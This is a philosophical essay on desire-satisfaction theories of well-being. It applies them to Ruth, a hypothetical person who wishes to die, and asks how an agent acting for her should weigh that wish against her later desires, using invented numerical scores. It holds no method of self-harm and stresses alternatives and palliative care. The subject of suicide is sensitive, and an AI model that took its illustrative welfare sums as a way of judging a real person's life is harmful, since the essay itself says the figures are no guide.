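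The argument so far depends on the assumption that satisfying an instrumental desire has no value of its own. Heathwood has come to doubt this because of the case of the father with the report card. The father may want the A's only as a means to something else, yet it seems good for him when they arrive. Heathwood suggests that what matters is whether a person is genuinely attracted to a thing, and that this usually coincides with wanting it for its own sake. If he is right, and Ruth finds the thought of being dead appealing, her wish might count even though she wants death only for relief.

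That would give the wish some weight, but it would not settle what is best for her. Unlike the father, who loses nothing when his son does well, Ruth would lose every later satisfaction. Heathwood makes a similar point with a person who diverts a runaway trolley onto herself to save five others. She gets the outcome she most prefers, but living would have been better for her because she would have had many more satisfactions. Ruth's attraction to death may also depend on her pain. If it fades when the pain does, the agent was right to treat the pain first.

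The other objection is that death may be the only means left. An agent can set an instrumental wish aside without loss only if it has another way to satisfy the basic desire behind it. According to *Prevalence of Ethical Issues in Patients with Advanced Cancer*, some patients wish to hasten death because of intolerable physical or psychological suffering that does not respond to treatment. Such a patient's desire for the suffering to stop is basic and still counts in full, so the fact that she wants death only as a means is not enough reason to set her wish aside.

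But a person in great distress is badly placed to judge whether any other option is left. Shneidman warned therapists about the word "only". He thought suicidal people's thinking narrows until they see just two possibilities, a perfect solution or death. One student, pregnant and unmarried, told him that death was her only way out. Together they listed everything else she could do, including things she had already rejected, and he asked her to rank the options. She liked none of them, but she no longer ranked death first. An agent should try something similar with Ruth, and bring in people who know more, such as a specialist in pain or palliative care, before it accepts that nothing else can help.

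### Wanting not to exist for its own sake

None of these alternatives would satisfy someone who wanted not to exist for its own sake. On the simple desire theory, that wish would count according to its strength, like any other basic desire. It is not clear that many people have this wish.

Buddhist texts call the craving for non-existence *vibhava-taṇhā*. The discourse that tradition regards as the Buddha's first lists it as a source of suffering, along with craving for sensual pleasure and craving for existence. But the *Itivuttaka*, an early collection, describes people who are troubled and disgusted by existence and therefore delight in the idea that death will annihilate them. Their craving seems to begin as an aversion to existing. Buddhists hold that death normally leads to rebirth, and that the remedy is to let go of the craving rather than satisfy it.

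Pallies thinks this advice makes some sense. Desire theorists usually have to deny that we would be better off without desires, since on their view we benefit only by getting what we want. But *taṇhā* seems to mean an unpleasant kind of desire, and if the advice is about aversions, a desire theorist can accept it. Aversions can make us worse off but never better off, so we lose nothing by being rid of them. If Ruth's wish not to exist is really an aversion to existing, she would lose nothing if it went away.

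The German philosopher Philipp Mainländer made non-existence the goal of everything. In *The Philosophy of Redemption* (1876), he imagined that God wanted not to exist, could not achieve this at once, and so broke up into a world that is slowly running down. On this view, living things want life only as a means to death, and Schopenhauer mistook the means for the end. But Mainländer argues that human beings should prefer not to exist because life contains suffering and nothingness is peaceful. Someone persuaded by that argument wants non-existence as a means to peace or to escape suffering.

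Perhaps a few people want not to exist and have no further reason. If Ruth were one of them, she would still want it after the agent had dealt with everything she complained of. But the same would be true if she had a reason she had not yet managed to tell anyone.

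## Whether a wish not to exist can be fulfilled

Suppose Ruth does want to be dead for its own sake. On the simple desire theory, her death would seem to do her at least some good, because she would get something she wants. But the version Heathwood defends includes a condition that rules this out.

Under the concurrence condition, a desire is satisfied only if the person gets the thing while she still wants it. Heathwood gives the example of fame. If he wants to be famous today but becomes famous tomorrow, when he no longer cares, his desire was not satisfied. How much he gains from fame depends on how strongly he wants it while he has it and how long he both has and wants it, not on how long he wanted it beforehand. Heathwood's reason for the condition, which is unrelated to death, is that it explains why we gain nothing from things we have lost interest in by the time they arrive, as often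 happens with the hair-cutting gadget.

Heathwood does not discuss the wish to be dead, but concurrence has a clear consequence for it:

1. A wish to be dead is satisfied at a given moment only if, at that moment, the person both has the wish and is dead.
2. Only living people have wishes.
3. So whenever Ruth wishes to be dead, she is alive, and the wish is frustrated.
4. Once she is dead she has no wish, so there is nothing left to satisfy or frustrate.
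5. So the wish is never satisfied.

The second step assumes that death ends a person's mental life, but so does anyone who wants to be permanently dead.

If the wish has a constant strength *s* and Ruth has it for a time *T*, it contributes −*s* × *T* to her welfare, which can never be more than zero. Satisfying a stronger desire usually does us more good, but a stronger wish to be dead only makes the frustration worse. Death would end the frustration, but so would anything that made the wish fade, and then Ruth could still get the other things she wants.

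Even this frustration may not lower Ruth's welfare if Pallies is right about attraction and aversion. On his view, it is not bad in itself to fail to get something we are merely attracted to. If Ruth is attracted to being dead but not averse to being alive, her wish does not affect her welfare.

Rewording the wish avoids this result only if Heathwood gives up his verdict about fame. Suppose that in January Ruth wants her life to end within the year, and it does. It was already true in January that her life would end that year, so she had the wish while its object was true. In the same way, it is already true today that Heathwood will be famous tomorrow. To keep his verdict, he has to count the object of his wish as occurring only when the fame arrives. If we treat Ruth's death the same way, her wish ends just as the death she wished for occurs.

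Wishes about dying are different from the wish to be dead. If Ruth wants to be at home at the end of her life, with her sister beside her, she can have both while she still wants them.

### Overvold's restriction

Overvold (1980), in *Self-interest and the Concept of Self-sacrifice*, proposes a different rule that also excludes the wish. He criticises the view that a person's interest lies in whatever she most wants when she knows all the facts, because it makes self-sacrifice impossible. Self-sacrifice must be voluntary and informed, and must leave the person worse off than she could have been. But on this view, whatever she does voluntarily and with full information is in her interest.

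In one of Overvold's examples, a father gives up his life for his sons' education. Heathwood (2011), in *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*, adds that the father would otherwise have had a long and satisfying life. He plainly loses a great deal, and a theory of welfare should not imply that he loses nothing.

Overvold's solution, set out in a footnote, is that a desire or aversion bears on a person's self-interest only if its object could not obtain at a given time unless she existed then. A father's desire to swim in a lake on Sunday counts, because he cannot swim on Sunday unless he exists on Sunday. His desire for his sons to graduate does not count, because they can graduate whether he exists or not. He can therefore sacrifice his own interest to theirs.

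Being dead fails this test because Ruth does not have to exist at noon to be dead at noon. On the usual view of death, she cannot exist then if she is dead. But a wish about how she dies passes, since she does have to exist at noon to be dying at home at noon.

Overvold allows that an excluded outcome can still affect a person's interest through its effects on her. If the sons' success makes their father happy, his happiness counts, because he has to exist to be happy. Being dead cannot affect Ruth in this way. Knowing that she could choose to die might comfort her while she is alive, as it did some patients in the studies of the wish to hasten death. That comfort would count, but she could have it without dying.

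The restriction does not exclude Ruth's aversion to pain, since she has to exist to be in pain. Overvold's account therefore does not settle whether living on would be better for her. That depends on how much of what she wants and how much of what she dreads the years ahead would contain.

Brandt had once defended a desire theory, and in 1982 he accepted Overvold's point that some of our desires must not count towards our welfare. But in *Overvold on Self-Interest and Self-Sacrifice* (1991), he found this restriction counterintuitive. He thought we should abandon the whole desire theory because we do not think an event worthwhile for someone who does not like it when it happens, and because the theory has no sensible account of what is good for a person whose desires change. He proposed instead that an event's value for a person depends on the total gratification it brings her, provided she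 would still feel that gratification if fully informed. A dead person feels no gratification, so on Brandt's view being dead does Ruth no good either.

Heathwood argues that Overvold's restriction is counterintuitive. If your strongest desire tonight is for your team to win, and it does, then surely something has gone well for you. Overvold has to deny this, because the team could have won if you had never existed. Concurrence allows it, because you still want the win when it happens.

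Concurrence makes no difference to a theory that compares whole lives. Heathwood calls one such theory Life Preferentism, on which the best life for a person is the one she prefers of all those she might lead. If Ruth prefers the life that ends soon, the theory implies that it is better for her, even if she no longer exists when her wish to be dead is fulfilled. Heathwood objects that we can prefer what turns out worse for us, as the thirsty man did at the polluted river. Life Preferentists can deal with such cases by requiring full information, but this does not help with Overvold's father, who is already fully informed. Overvold still asks what the person would choose, but he lets only the desires that pass his test affect the choice, so Ruth's wish to be dead could not count in favour of the shorter life. Heathwood avoids the problem because his theory adds up the satisfactions and frustrations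 within each life instead of asking which life she prefers.

### Theories without concurrence

As *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being* (2025) points out, people often get what they wanted only after they have stopped wanting it. Some desire theorists think these people can still benefit.

In *Desire-satisfaction and Welfare as Temporal* (2013), Dorsey imagines that in January 2010 you want to climb Mount Everest in 2012. During 2011 you lose the desire and come to dread the climb, but in 2012 somebody forces you to make it. If the climb benefits you, it is hard to say when. Dorsey answers that something can benefit you at a time only if you want it at that time, so any benefit falls in the period when you still wanted to climb.

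Bruckner (2013), in *Present desire satisfaction and past well-being*, also holds that getting what you once wanted can raise your past well-being. He starts from the fact that many desires take time to satisfy and that you benefit throughout that time. He argues that once we accept this, we should also accept longer gaps between the satisfaction and the benefit.

On these views, Ruth's death could satisfy her wish, and the benefit would belong to the time when she was alive and had the wish. Bruckner considers the objection that this would require her death to cause something in the past, but a later event can settle a fact about an earlier time without changing it. If it rains on Saturday, Thursday's forecast of Saturday rain was correct, although the rain had no effect on Thursday.

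It is harder to accept that events after Ruth's last weeks could have made those weeks better for her, even though they would have changed nothing she felt or did at the time. The philosopher David Velleman finds this view highly counterintuitive, whether or not it involves backward causation. A desire theorist may be less troubled, having already accepted that people can benefit without feeling satisfied.

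Dropping concurrence also means counting more of Ruth's other desires. Suppose she has always wanted to see her sister's children grow up. If concurrence is required, her death does not frustrate that desire, because she no longer has it when they grow up without her, and she only loses the satisfaction she would have had. If concurrence is not required, her death does frustrate it. So a theorist who counts her wish to be dead must also count the hopes and plans that her death would defeat, perhaps including some she has given up.

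Duncan Purves, in *Desire satisfaction, death, and time* (2017), argues that some benefits belong to a combination of times, in this case the time when a person has a desire and the time when what they desire is the case. On this view too, Ruth's wish can be fulfilled. The benefit would belong to her last months and the time after her death together, not to either alone. Purves uses the same idea to answer Epicurus's question about when death is bad for the person who dies. But Ruth exists for only part of the combined time, and it is not obvious that anyone can be better off over such a period.

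### Desires that no longer apply

So far we have assumed that a desire is either satisfied or frustrated. Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley think some desires are neither. On their view, every desire has an object and a condition, and is cancelled if the condition fails. They compare this to a conditional bet, which nobody wins or loses if its condition is not met. *Desires with Presuppositions* (2008) gives the example of wanting an ice cream later if you still feel like it. If you stop feeling like it and never have one, the earlier desire has not been frustrated. The obvious way to count a cancelled desire is to give it no weight.

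Many of Ruth's desires may be conditional on her being alive. Gorman (2016) gives the example of wanting to go on wearing youthful clothing if one lives into one's nineties. Someone who dies at seventy has not had that desire frustrated, and it gave her no reason to live to ninety. Ruth may likewise want a warm flat and a good dentist only if she goes on living. If so, her death cancels these desires, and an agent should not count them as frustrated by it. But death does frustrate what philosophers call categorical desires, which are not conditional on being alive. According to *Reconsidering Categorical Desire Views* (2015), these desires give a person reason to go on living.

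It is easy to apply the idea of conditional desires too widely. *Desires with Presuppositions* discusses someone who wants tea only if there is sugar. She is better described as wanting tea with sugar, so if there is no sugar, she has not got what she wanted. The paper suggests that a desire is not conditional if, when the supposed condition fails, going without the thing is still in some way bad from the person's own point of view. By this test, Ruth's desire to see her sister's children grow up is probably not conditional on her being alive, since she may well regret that she would miss it.

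A stronger desire can also outweigh a weaker one without cancelling it. If Ruth wants to die more than she wants to see the children grow up, she still wants both. An agent that dropped the weaker desire from its list would make a mistake.

The wish to be dead can be conditional. Ruth may want to be dead only if her pain continues, in which case successful treatment cancels the wish without frustrating it. Or she may want to be dead only if she would not have changed her mind had she lived. An agent can ask her while she is alive whether her wish has this condition, but after her death nobody could find out whether the condition had been met.

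Liz Harman suggests that many desires of this kind are really unconditional, and that the person has not thought them through. A child who wants to be a fireman may assume he will still want to be one as an adult. *Theorizing about Desire* (2008) replies that treating such desires as conditional neatly explains why they do not affect welfare when the condition fails.

Shaw (2019), in *Desire and Satisfaction*, thinks we can explain these cases without cancelled desires. Tom wants to eat, loses his appetite, and then eats anyway to avoid offending his host. McDaniel and Bradley deny that this satisfies his earlier desire. Shaw replies that "satisfied" can mean that what Tom wanted has come true, that he has a desire whose object is true, or that his desire has ended in the normal way, as hunger ends when we eat. What Tom wanted came true, but his desire had ended before he ate.

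The distinction helps to explain what Ruth's death would achieve. What she wanted would come true, but she would no longer have a desire for it to satisfy. Her wish would also end, but a desire can end without the person getting what she wanted. Wittgenstein mocked the view that whatever ends a desire is what the person wanted. On that view, he said, if he wanted an apple and a punch in the stomach took away his appetite, the punch was what he wanted.

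An agent designed only to make what Ruth prefers come true can succeed by bringing about her death, even if that does her no good. Concurrence gives the agent a reason to hold back only if it also aims to benefit her.

### Whether the exclusion is principled

The theories give these verdicts on a basic desire to be dead:

| Theory | Can her death satisfy the wish? |
|---|---|
| Desire theory with concurrence | No. Death can only end the frustration. |
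| Overvold's restriction | The wish does not count, though wishes about how she dies do. |
| Brandt's gratification theory | Being dead brings her no gratification, so it does her no good. |
| Benefit at the time of the desire | Yes, and the benefit belongs to the time when she had the wish. |
| Benefit at a combination of times | Yes, but she does not exist for part of the combined time. |
| Conditional desires | Neither satisfied nor frustrated if the condition fails. Otherwise it depends on the theory of timing. |
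| Life Preferentism | The theory ranks the life she prefers as best, without asking whether the wish is satisfied. |

Heathwood devised his rule to explain why we gain nothing from things we no longer want, and Overvold devised his to allow for self-sacrifice. Neither was trying to deal with people who want to die, so the exclusion isn't merely convenient. But both rules exclude more than their purposes require.

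The buyer who has lost interest in his gadget is still alive and can be disappointed by it, whereas dying would not mean that Ruth had changed her mind. Heathwood could explain the gadget case with a weaker rule, under which a desire goes unsatisfied if the person is still alive when she gets the thing but no longer wants it. That rule would not exclude the wish to be dead.

Overvold's reason for his restriction fits Ruth's case even less well. He excludes outcomes that can happen whether or not the person exists, because they seem irrelevant to her self-interest. The sons' graduation is such an outcome, but Ruth can be dead only if she no longer exists, and her being dead concerns her directly.

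A desire theorist can accept concurrence in its full form, but then has to apply it to everyone's wishes about what happens after they die. On that view, carrying out a man's funeral plans or publishing his last book does him no good. There may be other reasons to do these things, such as a promise or the comfort of his family. But if an agent carries out his plans for his own sake, it cannot consistently tell Ruth that her wish does not count because she won't be there when it comes true.

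## The present wish and the desires of later years

Ruth wants to die now. If she lives for another thirty years, she will come to want many other things, including some she has never thought about. An agent that aims to give her what she wants has to decide whether those later desires count.

Later desires clearly count in ordinary planning. Suppose Ruth took no interest in her old age. An agent managing her money would still do her a favour by paying into a pension, because she will want the money when she is seventy. But Ruth will reach seventy whether or not the agent pays into the pension. A choice between living and dying determines whether her later desires will exist at all, and some philosophers think this makes a difference.

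### The outcome she prefers

In Heathwood's Trolley Variation, a person turns a runaway trolley away from five workers and onto herself. She pulls the lever because each of the workers matters as much as she does. Nobody forced her, so this seems to be the outcome she wanted most. If the best outcome for a person is the one she most prefers, then she acted in her own best interest, which is absurd.

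Heathwood's own theory avoids this result because it adds up the satisfactions and frustrations in each outcome, and she has no further satisfactions in the outcome she chose. He calls this reply the appeal to future desires.

If he is right, the agent can accept that Ruth prefers death to every other option and still conclude that living would be better for her, provided her later years contain enough satisfaction.

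### Parfit's addict

Derek Parfit called theories that add up all the satisfactions and frustrations in a life "summative", and he thought they had an unacceptable consequence. Suppose he injects you with an addictive drug. You then wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful in itself. It would become very painful if you had to wait more than an hour, but he has given you ample supplies, so you never have to. The injections and their after-effects are also neither pleasant nor painful, and the rest of your day goes on as before.

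If the desire has a strength of 10, a summative theory adds 10 to your total every morning, or 3,650 a year. The theory therefore implies that Parfit has done you an enormous favour, which he finds implausible. The case matters for Ruth because the appeal to future desires relies on the same kind of sum. If cravings like these can raise the total, a large total for her remaining years is poor evidence that those years would be good for her. An agent could raise the total by giving her cravings that are easy to satisfy.

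Parfit suggested counting only global desires, which are about one's whole life or about some part of it considered as a whole. You would probably prefer your present life to the addict's, however many injections the addict gets, so on a global theory the addiction does not benefit you. But the person who pulls the lever prefers the life that ends on the track to any other life open to her, and Ruth likewise prefers the shorter life. Counting only global desires therefore makes Ruth's present wish decisive again. Heathwood compares the two cases to Scylla and Charybdis, because a desire theorist who avoids one runs into the other.

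He thinks his distinction between two senses of "want" avoids both. The addict is disposed to take the drug, but nothing about it appeals to him, so taking it does him no good. A theorist who counts only genuine attraction can therefore still add up satisfactions over a whole life. Parfit had considered ignoring desires that a person would prefer not to have. He rejected the idea because someone in great pain would prefer not to have the desire for the pain to stop, and that desire surely counts.

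### One life under three rules

The rules lead to very different conclusions about the same future. Suppose Ruth faces five bad years, each with frustrations of 8 and no satisfactions, followed by twenty-five better ones, each with satisfactions of 12 and frustrations of 6. For simplicity, suppose dying now scores 0. The figures are invented, and nobody could measure a real person's future this way.

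A summative theory gives

5 × (−8) + 25 × (12 − 6) = −40 + 150 = +110,

so living on is much better for her. The total stays below zero for more than eleven years, however. An agent that looked only ten years ahead would get −40 + 30 = −10 and reach the opposite verdict.

Only the future Ruth would really have counts here, even if she expects a different one. If she believes that all thirty years will be like the first five, she expects a total of −240. Her wish to die would make sense given that belief, but the total she expects is 350 too low.

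Now suppose that only frustrations count. The result is

5 × (−8) + 25 × (−6) = −190,

which is worse than 0, so this rule ranks death above living on. It would do so however well the later years went. If the satisfactions in each of them came to 1,200 instead of 12, the result would still be −190. Since nearly everyone has some frustrated desires ahead of them, the rule gives the same verdict on almost any life, including the lives of people who are delighted to be alive. Critics take this as a refutation of the rule, and it is hard to see how a theory of what is good for people could survive it.

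A global theory assigns no value to either life until we know which whole life Ruth prefers. If she prefers the shorter one, it is better for her, and the twenty-five good years make no difference unless the thought of them changes her mind. But although she prefers the shorter life today, she may well prefer the longer one in twenty years' time, if she is still alive. A global theorist who goes by today's answer has made the present wish decisive, and one who combines her answers from different times has gone back to adding up preferences.

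### Desires that do not exist yet

Most of the +110 comes from desires Ruth does not have today. R. M. Hare thought such desires count. In the 1981 book that set out his preference utilitarianism, he held that a prudent person gives priority to what she wants now for the present and what she will want later for that later time. A wish today to be dead next year is neither, so under Hare's rule it does not count towards what is prudent.

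Brian Barry took a different view in 1989, in reply to John Rawls. Rawls had complained that anyone with a desire-based theory of value must be ready to abandon her attachments and loyalties whenever new ones promise more satisfaction overall. Barry answered that Rawls had misunderstood the idea. On Barry's view, it is good to satisfy the wants I actually have, but this gives me no reason to acquire new ones. Dietz calls this view reactive in *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires* (2023). On the opposite, proactive view, a person benefits from gaining a new desire that is then satisfied. Heathwood's theory is proactive, because an extra satisfied desire adds to the total.

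Christoph Fehige has an example that favours the reactive view. We paint the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red and give Kate a pill that makes her wish the tree were red. It is hard to believe that we have done her a favour. Dietz adds that we normally try to make the world fit our desires, so changing our desires to fit the world can look like cheating.

On the other hand, introducing a friend to a hobby she will come to love seems to benefit her. The reactive view also does not easily explain why some deaths are bad. A newborn baby, a carefree teenager and a heartbroken lover may have no strong desires about the distant future, yet each would benefit greatly from a long and happy life. On the reactive view, much of what makes that life happy would not count, because they do not want it yet.

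Ruth is much more like the heartbroken lover than like Kate. Kate's new wish came from a pill and has nothing to do with the rest of her life. Ruth's later desires would mostly grow out of the people she met and the things she did, as her present ones have. Ruth might object that medical treatment would give her new desires just as the pill gave Kate hers. Connie Rosati makes a related point. She thinks hypnosis and indoctrination could make a person fit a set of concerns that do not suit her. But a treatment that lets Ruth enjoy her friends again would restore something she used to care about.

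Peter Singer described a way to accept both that Kate gains nothing from the pill and that she gains something if we paint the tree once she has the wish. He imagined a moral ledger in which creating an unsatisfied preference enters a debit, and satisfying it cancels the debit without adding a credit. The pill and the paint together leave Kate where she started, but if she has already taken the pill, the paint cancels a debit. Fehige defends this view under the name antifrustrationism. In each of Ruth's better years, the ledger would show debits of 18, of which 12 are cancelled and 6 remain, which is how the rule that counts only frustrations gives −190.

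Fehige accepts that the view is very pessimistic. It implies that a perfectly satisfied life is no better for a person than never having been born, and that a life with a single frustrated desire is worse. Michael Lockwood objected that on such a view it would be wrong to have children unless some weightier preference required it.

An antifrustrationist can reply that ending a life is different from not starting one. Living people have plans, and nearly all want very much to go on living, so their deaths would leave large debits that nobody could cancel. David Benatar similarly defends his own view, that coming into existence is always a harm. He argues that this does not mean people would be better off dying, because an early death is usually a further harm, and a worse one than continuing to live.

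This reply has two weaknesses for the antifrustrationist. First, she has to give up concurrence, since otherwise a person's death frustrates nothing. Second, an agent that followed this rule would give the least protection to people who are in despair and have stopped wanting to live. If Ruth no longer cares about her plans, her death would frustrate little, and the antifrustrationist has to weigh that against thirty years of frustrations.

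Dietz considers another defence of the reactive view, which makes welfare depend on who is judging it. A desire would not count from the perspective of someone whose choice determines whether it comes into existence, but it would count from everyone else's. If the agent could prevent Ruth's death, her later desires would depend on what it did, so it would have to leave them out. Her sister, who lives abroad and can do nothing, could count them. The agent and the sister could then know all the same facts about Ruth and still be right to disagree about whether living would be good for her. Dietz considers this sort of relativity a serious drawback, and an agent trying to find out what is good for Ruth could hardly accept it.

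The case for leaving out Ruth's later desires is therefore weak. It rests mainly on examples of pointless or artificial desires, and the theories that accommodate those examples are wrong about the value of ordinary lives.

### Reasons to go on living

Even an agent that counted only Ruth's present desires might find that some of them favour living. Bernard Williams argued that wanting something gives you a reason to resist whatever would prevent you from getting it, and death prevents a person from getting most of what she wants. He excepted conditional desires, such as the desire to scratch an itch, because you would be just as content if the itch went away. But if Ruth has categorical desires, such as her wish to see her sister's children grow up, she already has some reason to go on living, whatever else she wants.

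An agent can ask Ruth what she still cares about today, without having to persuade her that she will have new interests in ten years, which she may find impossible to imagine. Her answer gives a reason to live that is her own, though it may not outweigh her wish to die.

But categorical desires cannot fully explain why death is bad. McMahan, in *Preferences, Death, and the Ethics of Killing*, points out that infants have hardly any, and presumably none while they are asleep. If death were bad only because it prevented these desires from being satisfied, it could be bad for an awake baby but not for a sleeping one. *Reconsidering Categorical Desire Views* adds that such views imply that it is not bad for someone to go without resuscitation after a bad death, presumably because she no longer has any desires.

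McMahan also argues that adults can lose a great deal that they do not yet want. Some people agree to have a child only because their partner longs for one. They may have thought about parenthood for years without wanting it. Once the child is born, being a parent comes to matter more to them than anything they cared about before. If they had died a year earlier, they would have lost this.

A harder case is a teenager who despises what he will care about in middle age. He would rather die young, though not right now, than become that sort of adult. McMahan thinks the loss of those later goods could still make his death worse for him. McMahan admits that this is controversial, because it weighs desires the teenager has not yet formed against his deliberate rejection of them. But he notes that a longer life with conflicting values can seem better as a whole than a shorter one without the conflict,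 especially to the person living it. Ruth may feel something like what the teenager feels if she cannot bear the idea of becoming someone who has made peace with what happened to her. On McMahan's view, what she would value later still counts despite that feeling.

He gives later goods less than their full weight, though. In his account, the loss of a future good matters less if the person who dies is only weakly connected, by memory, intention and character, to the person who would have enjoyed it. It matters more if she already wants the good, or if much of what she has done was for the sake of it. He also thinks the wish to go on living makes death slightly worse, even for someone who has almost nothing to live for.

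McMahan gives no figures for these weights, but in a case like Ruth's the outcome could depend on them. If the five bad years count in full and the better years count for half, the total is −40 + 75 = +35. If the better years count for only a quarter, the total is −40 + 37.5 = −2.5. But someone who recovers from a long illness usually remembers who she was and loves many of the same people, so only a very great change in Ruth would justify discounting the better years that heavily.

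McMahan also uses Williams's distinction to answer Parfit's example of the addict. He proposes that satisfying a conditional desire should count for nothing, while frustrating one should still count against a life. The morning injection is like scratching an itch, so it adds nothing. But this may leave out too much. A good dinner or a warm bath seems to make a day better, even if nobody would stay alive for it, and a life may contain many such pleasures. Ruth's better years contain satisfactions of 12 each. If 8 of the 12 come from categorical desires, the total is −40 + 25 × (8 − 6) = +10. If only 6 do, it is −40. Heathwood's answer to Parfit seems preferable, since it can count any pleasure that really appeals to her.

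### Judging a life as a whole

Adding up may be the wrong method even if the agent counts the right desires. In *Aggregation within lives*, Temkin (2009) argues that sums are often deeply implausible as a measure of how good a whole life is. He discusses a problem first considered by J. M. E. McTaggart, a version of which also appears in Parfit. For example, a life of fifty rich years worth 20 each totals 1,000, while a life of 200,000 years worth 0.01 each totals 2,000. A summative theory ranks the second life higher, although hardly anyone would choose it.

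McMahan thinks that this example works against summative theories, though the addict example does not, and he concludes that a person's preference between whole futures is often a better guide to their value than the sum. He adds that such preferences are not always reliable, because they can be distorted or irrational, so his conclusion may not support Ruth's present wish. Most people would prefer fifty rich years to 200,000 dull ones on any day, whereas Ruth's preference may depend a good deal on how she feels this month.

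Kamm (2025), in *The Rationality of Suicide*, considers both adding up future goods and bads and evaluating a life as a whole. These methods can lead to different conclusions because a sum doesn't depend on the order of events. If the twenty-five better years came first and the five bad ones last, the total would still be +110, but many people think a life that recovers is better than one that declines.

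Kamm also considers a prudential prerogative, which would permit a person not to maximise the good in her own life, and discusses why reasons might justify suicide without requiring it. The absence of a requirement matters most for people whose prospects are poor. A theory that only compared totals of good and bad would seem to imply that someone whose future held more bad than good had made a mistake by choosing to live. If a person may reasonably choose less than the best for herself, she has made no mistake, and nobody may tell her that she ought to die.

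The same prerogative might make it reasonable for Ruth to give up a future worth +110, but it would not follow that the agent should help her. Ruth may spend her savings on something that does her little good, but a trustee who manages the money for her benefit may not. Likewise, an agent that aims at Ruth's good cannot justify helping her by pointing out that she was free to neglect her own good. This argument does not apply to an agent that aims only to carry out her choices.

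To compare whole lives, the agent must also know which life Ruth would have if she did not die. *Where's the Harm in Dying?* (2005) discusses an example from McMahan's later work, in which a young man with leukaemia dies of a haemorrhage. Without the haemorrhage he would soon have died of another complication, but without the leukaemia he would have lived for many years. His death looks like a release if we imagine him without the haemorrhage and a tragedy if we imagine him without the leukaemia, and it is not clear that either comparison is the only correct one. The essay suggests that we may not need a comparison to explain why death is a harm. Losing one's sight seems to be a harm because sight is good, even if one's life goes better afterwards. Perhaps death is a harm in the same way, because it takes away the basic powers of a living person, although the essay leaves open whether those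 powers are still good when life no longer offers anything of value.

In Ruth's case, the comparison depends partly on the agent, because it may be able to help shorten her five bad years. Suppose treatment, or a change in her circumstances, would reduce them to two and give her three more of the better years. The total would then be 2 × (−8) + 28 × 6 = +152. An agent that compared her death only with the future she faces today would undervalue the life it could help her to have.

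## How a passing want differs from a lasting wish

Ruth may have had her wish to die for a few weeks or for most of her life. The duration doesn't matter under the simple desire theory, which counts only how strongly she wants something when she gets it.

### Strength at a single moment

Mariqueo-Russell, in *Well-being and the Problem of Unstable Desires* (2023), argues that counting only a desire's strength at the moment it is satisfied leads to the wrong verdicts. A driver in a rage may want very badly to shout at another motorist, though the desire will be gone in a minute. He may also have wanted for years, less intensely, to finish writing a book. On this view, shouting does him more good than finishing the book. And if his interest in the book dips just before he writes the last word, he gains much less than he would have by finishing a moment earlier.

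Despair can presumably produce strong, short-lived desires as easily as rage can. An agent that always acted on Ruth's strongest desire of the moment might act on a wish to die that she felt only briefly, during unusually deep despair.

A defender of the simple theory could reply that the desire to shout only *feels* strong. Mariqueo-Russell agrees that a desire can feel stronger or weaker than it is. Someone who forgets to pay off her credit card still wants to avoid the fine, although she feels nothing. Most people want to keep their jobs but rarely notice the desire until their jobs are at risk. Ruth's desire to see her sister's children grow up could be dormant in the same way, and an agent that asked only what she felt most strongly tonight might miss it. But this reply only makes the problem rarer, because some passing desires really are strong and long-standing ones do change in strength.

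Heathwood allows for such changes by treating desires as occurring at instants, each with its own strength. Mariqueo-Russell objects that this gives activities far too much weight compared with achievements. If an instant lasts a second, someone who wants to play football for ninety minutes, and does, satisfies 5,400 desires, while someone who wants to reach the summit of Everest satisfies one when she gets there. She may satisfy more by being glad about it for years afterwards, but not if she reaches the summit at the very end of her life.

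### Average strength and time

Mariqueo-Russell's own proposal, the stability-adjusted desire theory, uses the average strength of a desire over the time the person has it. The longer the person has the desire, the greater the effect of satisfying or frustrating it. He suggests multiplying strength by time, with each extra unit of time adding less than the one before. Otherwise, a weak desire that lasted for decades would count for overwhelmingly more than a strong recent one. He also allows that extra time might eventually add nothing.

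He does not give a formula. The following one is invented for illustration and is only one of many that would fit his description:

score = average strength × log₁₀(1 + days held).

The table compares it with two other rules, one that ignores time and one that counts every day equally.

| Desire | Strength alone | Strength × log₁₀(1 + days) | Strength × days |
|---|---|---|---|
| A want of strength 9, held for 2 days | 9 | 4.3 | 18 |
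| A desire of strength 4, held for 20 years | 4 | 15.5 | 29,200 |
| A wish to die of strength 6, held for 10 years | 6 | 21.4 | 21,900 |

(These figures show how the rules behave. They cannot measure anybody's actual wish, and they are no guide to what anyone should do.)

The formula gives the result Mariqueo-Russell wants in the first two cases, since the twenty-year desire now counts for much more than the two-day want. But the wish to die scores higher than either. A theory that gives extra weight to lasting desires also gives it to a lasting wish to die, so an agent cannot decide what to do from duration alone.

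The score of 21.4 also doesn't show that death would be best for the person. Two desires like the one in the second row would together score 30.9, and most people have many more than two. The order of the last two rows depends on how fast returns diminish. If every day counts equally, the twenty-year desire scores higher than the wish to die. Mariqueo-Russell explains why returns should diminish, but not how fast.

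In his doctoral thesis, *A Defence of the Desire Theory of Well-being* (2023), Mariqueo-Russell concludes that if we can influence our desires, it is prudent to quickly lose those that are unlikely to be fulfilled and to keep long-standing desires for things we can attain. His theory can be held with or without concurrence, the requirement that a desire and its object exist at the same time. With concurrence, a wish to be dead can never be fulfilled, because the person no longer has the wish once dead, so it would be among the desires to lose.

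### What an average leaves out

Suppose two desires last equally long and have the same average strength, but one triples in strength while the other falls to a third of its initial strength. The stability-adjusted theory implies that satisfying either is equally good. Some people think the growing desire should count for more. Mariqueo-Russell answers that satisfying the growing desire usually feels better, and that this difference is already included in the theory because we also desire pleasure and satisfaction.

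That may be a good answer about what a satisfaction is worth, but an agent deciding how to respond to Ruth also needs to know whether her wish is getting stronger or weaker. Her wish would average 6 over the past year whether it fell steadily from 9 to 3 or rose steadily from 3 to 9. If it fell, it may soon be gone, but if it rose, she needs help urgently.

An average also doesn't show how much a wish varies in strength. A wish that stays at 6 has the same average as one that spends half its time at 2 and half at 10, but only the first is a lasting wish in the strict sense of a desire held over a long time without large swings in strength. So despite its name, the stability-adjusted theory gives no extra weight to stability itself.

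The theory also implies, oddly, that a desire counts for more the longer someone waits to satisfy it, other things being equal. Mariqueo-Russell accepts this for some desires, such as wanting to climb Everest at some point in one's life, which can grow from a fancy into a serious ambition. It seems absurd for thirst, but he points out that a thirsty person who waits is both frustrated and uncomfortable in the meantime, so delay does her no good overall.

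Suppose an agent spends three months looking for ways to help Ruth. Her wish then scores higher than it did at the start, even if nothing but the date has changed. The agent should not treat this increase as a new argument for her death.

### How wishes change within a day

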